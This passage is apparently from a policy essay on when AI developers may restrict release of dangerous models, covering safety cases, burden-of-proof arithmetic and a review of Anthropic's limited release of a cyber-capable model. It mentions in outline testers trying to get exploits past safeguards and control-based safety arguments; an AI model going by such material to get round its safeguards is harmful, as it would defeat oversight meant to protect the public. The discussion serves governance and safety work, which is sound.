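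A developer may not know which safeguard works until it has tried one, and a mistake could hurt people who took no part in the decision. This is a good reason to start with a strict safeguard but not to keep it, because trusted testers can try to break a milder one while the strict one still protects the public. The developer can switch once the milder one withstands their tests.

A developer that gives its model to selected organisations should choose them fairly. Schneier on Security objects that Anthropic decided on its own which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that people who had no say would suffer if the company missed something. The article recommends giving supervised access to academic researchers and specialists in medical devices or industrial equipment, because a few dozen large companies lack their expertise.

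Each additional partner with access to the model makes a leak more likely, so a developer cannot admit everyone. But it can publish its criteria, accept applications and give reasons when it refuses. It could also search a small company's software for flaws on the company's behalf, which would protect the company's customers without giving anyone else access. Cost also matters, because a small maker of hospital software may not be able to pay what a bank can.

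Finally, the developer should set a date for reviewing the restriction and say what evidence would end it. OpenAI announced no conditions for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company introduced Mythos 5 in June with "a goal of opening up more broadly in the future", which is too vague to check.

A fixed date could pressure a developer to release a model before it is safe, especially if customers have planned around that date. The developer can reduce this pressure by promising only to decide on that date whether to release the model. If it extends the restriction, it should publish its reasons, just as someone who postpones disclosing a software flaw would have to explain the delay.

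### Safety cases and cases for danger

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument and the regulator examines it, so the regulator does not have to find every danger itself.

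Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for AI in 2024 and described four kinds of argument a developer might use. It could argue that its model cannot cause a disaster, that controls would stop the model from causing one, that the model can be trusted even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The developer would divide its main claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. For a cyber model, it might claim that classifiers catch nearly all requests for exploits, that the company closes the accounts of people who keep trying, and that thieves cannot copy the weights.

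Such a document can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because they usually write the safety case after spending a great deal on the model. An outside reviewer whose job is to find faults in the argument would make that less likely.

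A developer could set out a case for danger in the same form. The main claim might be that general release would probably lead to cyberattacks on hospitals that attackers could not carry out with existing tools. The developer would then need evidence that the model can write the exploits, that attackers would get it and use it, that hospitals could not repair their software in time, and that restricting the model would help.

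The first of these claims is easier to prove than its opposite. Tests can show that a model has at least a certain ability but not that it has no more than that, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues. The later claims are harder to prove because they depend on what attackers and hospitals do.

A case that a model is dangerous should have the same form as a safety case, but it does not need to be as strong. If it has five steps and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole case has about a 33 per cent chance. That could justify restricting a model for a few months, although a safety case with the same chance of being right would be useless. A developer that had to prove danger as thoroughly as safety might also have to release the model before it finished the proof. It would be more sensible to accept a short case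 at first and require a fuller one if the restriction continues.

### Who should have to prove what

Someone has to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. They point out that food and drug makers cannot be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and they want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds. A wrongful release may be impossible to undo, which suggests that developers should have to prove a model is safe before releasing it.

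Withholding a harmless model deprives people of its benefits, and withholding a useful security tool leaves them without a defence. A developer that keeps using a model it withholds also gains power over everyone else. A rule that always favoured withholding would therefore benefit large companies with powerful private models.

A simple calculation shows how the two errors compare. Suppose that wrongly withholding a harmless model for three months costs the public $100 million, and wrongly releasing a dangerous one costs $900 million. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, withholding it is better when:

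*p* × $900 million > (1 − *p*) × $100 million

This is true whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. If the developer planned to publish the weights and the possible damage rose to $9.9 billion, a probability above 1 per cent would be enough. If a rival had already released a similar model, so that the developer's release could add only $300 million of damage, the probability would have to be above 25 per cent.

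The burden of proof should therefore depend on whether the developer can reverse the release, and it should grow over time. A developer can reasonably restrict a model for a few weeks on weak evidence, but it needs better evidence to keep the restriction after rivals have caught up or defenders have had time to prepare. Outsiders should also have a say in the estimates, because the developer chooses the figures but the public bears most of the harm from either releasing or restricting the model.

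A private company that quietly decides not to sell a model seems to owe nobody an explanation, just as a bakery can stop making a cake without giving reasons. But the public still has an interest in any danger from running the model internally.

The reply is weaker if the company expects people to act on its warning. Hospitals that postpone other work to repair their software are worse off if the warning is false. The reply also fails when the company gives its model to one bank but not to another, because the company is supplying the model and deciding who gets protection. A company that uses its warning to ask for new laws should also provide evidence, since those laws would bind its competitors and anyone else proposing them would have to justify them.

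If every developer that announces a danger had to provide evidence, some might keep quiet to avoid the work. California's confidential summaries partly avoid this problem, because large developers must send them whether or not they have announced a danger. Governments could also base other duties on what a model can do instead of what its developer says about it.

### Applying the standards to Mythos Preview

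Anthropic published far more about Mythos Preview than OpenAI did about GPT-2, but it met some of the standards much better than others.

| Standard | What Anthropic provided | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Name the people at risk and the path to harm | Cyberattacks on people who rely on vulnerable software | An estimate of how many would suffer, and how badly |
| Compare with existing tools | Comparisons with its own earlier models | A full comparison with rivals' models, given the same help |
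| State the assumptions | Some limits of the tests, such as the missing Firefox sandbox | Assumptions about attackers and the speed of repairs |
| Publish failures | Some failed attacks in April; an error rate for checked reports in May | The number of false alarms before the model's own checks |
| Allow independent checks | Tests by AISI; reviews by six security firms | An outside review of the decision to restrict the model |
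| Choose the least restrictive measure | Access that Anthropic could widen or withdraw | Evidence that milder safeguards would have failed in April |
| Give access fairly | About 150 more partners in June, in over 15 countries | A published method for choosing between applicants |
| Set a review date | A promise of general release after better safeguards | A date, and a test for the safeguards |

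The evidence about the model's abilities was strong enough to justify a short restriction in April. AISI had confirmed some of these abilities, and software makers had an immediate use for the extra time. Anthropic could have informed the public sooner. Its *Securing critical software for the AI era* says that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when the company announced it.

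Anthropic was vaguer about who was in danger. In June, it estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it did not explain in the announcement how it reached this figure. "Affect" could mean anything from losing access to email for an hour to dying in hospital. Choosing partners by the number of people they serve also puts small companies at a disadvantage, since a firm whose heart monitors keep 50,000 patients alive would rank below one whose calendar app has 100 million users.

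The new partners included organisations in power, water and healthcare, which the first group had largely lacked. Anthropic also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Two hundred partners are at most 0.2 per cent of that number.

A restriction is worth more if people use the time to repair their software, but early progress was discouraging. By 22 May, Anthropic had told software maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had repaired 75. Schneier on Security found it suspicious that so few had been fixed and criticised Anthropic for saying "trust us" instead of releasing details. Anthropic had explained that most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet passed and that some overworked maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. If a shortage of maintainers was delaying repairs, paying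 for more of them might have protected the public better than a longer restriction.

The most serious gap was the lack of a test for ending the restriction. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released Fable 5 with new safeguards. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had finished months of work that week or had accepted weaker protection than it first intended.

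Anthropic could have avoided this doubt by announcing a test in April. For example, it could have promised to release the model once outside experts had spent 500 hours trying to get a working exploit past the safeguards without obtaining anything that other public models could not already produce. Critics could then have argued before the release that 500 hours was too few or too many.
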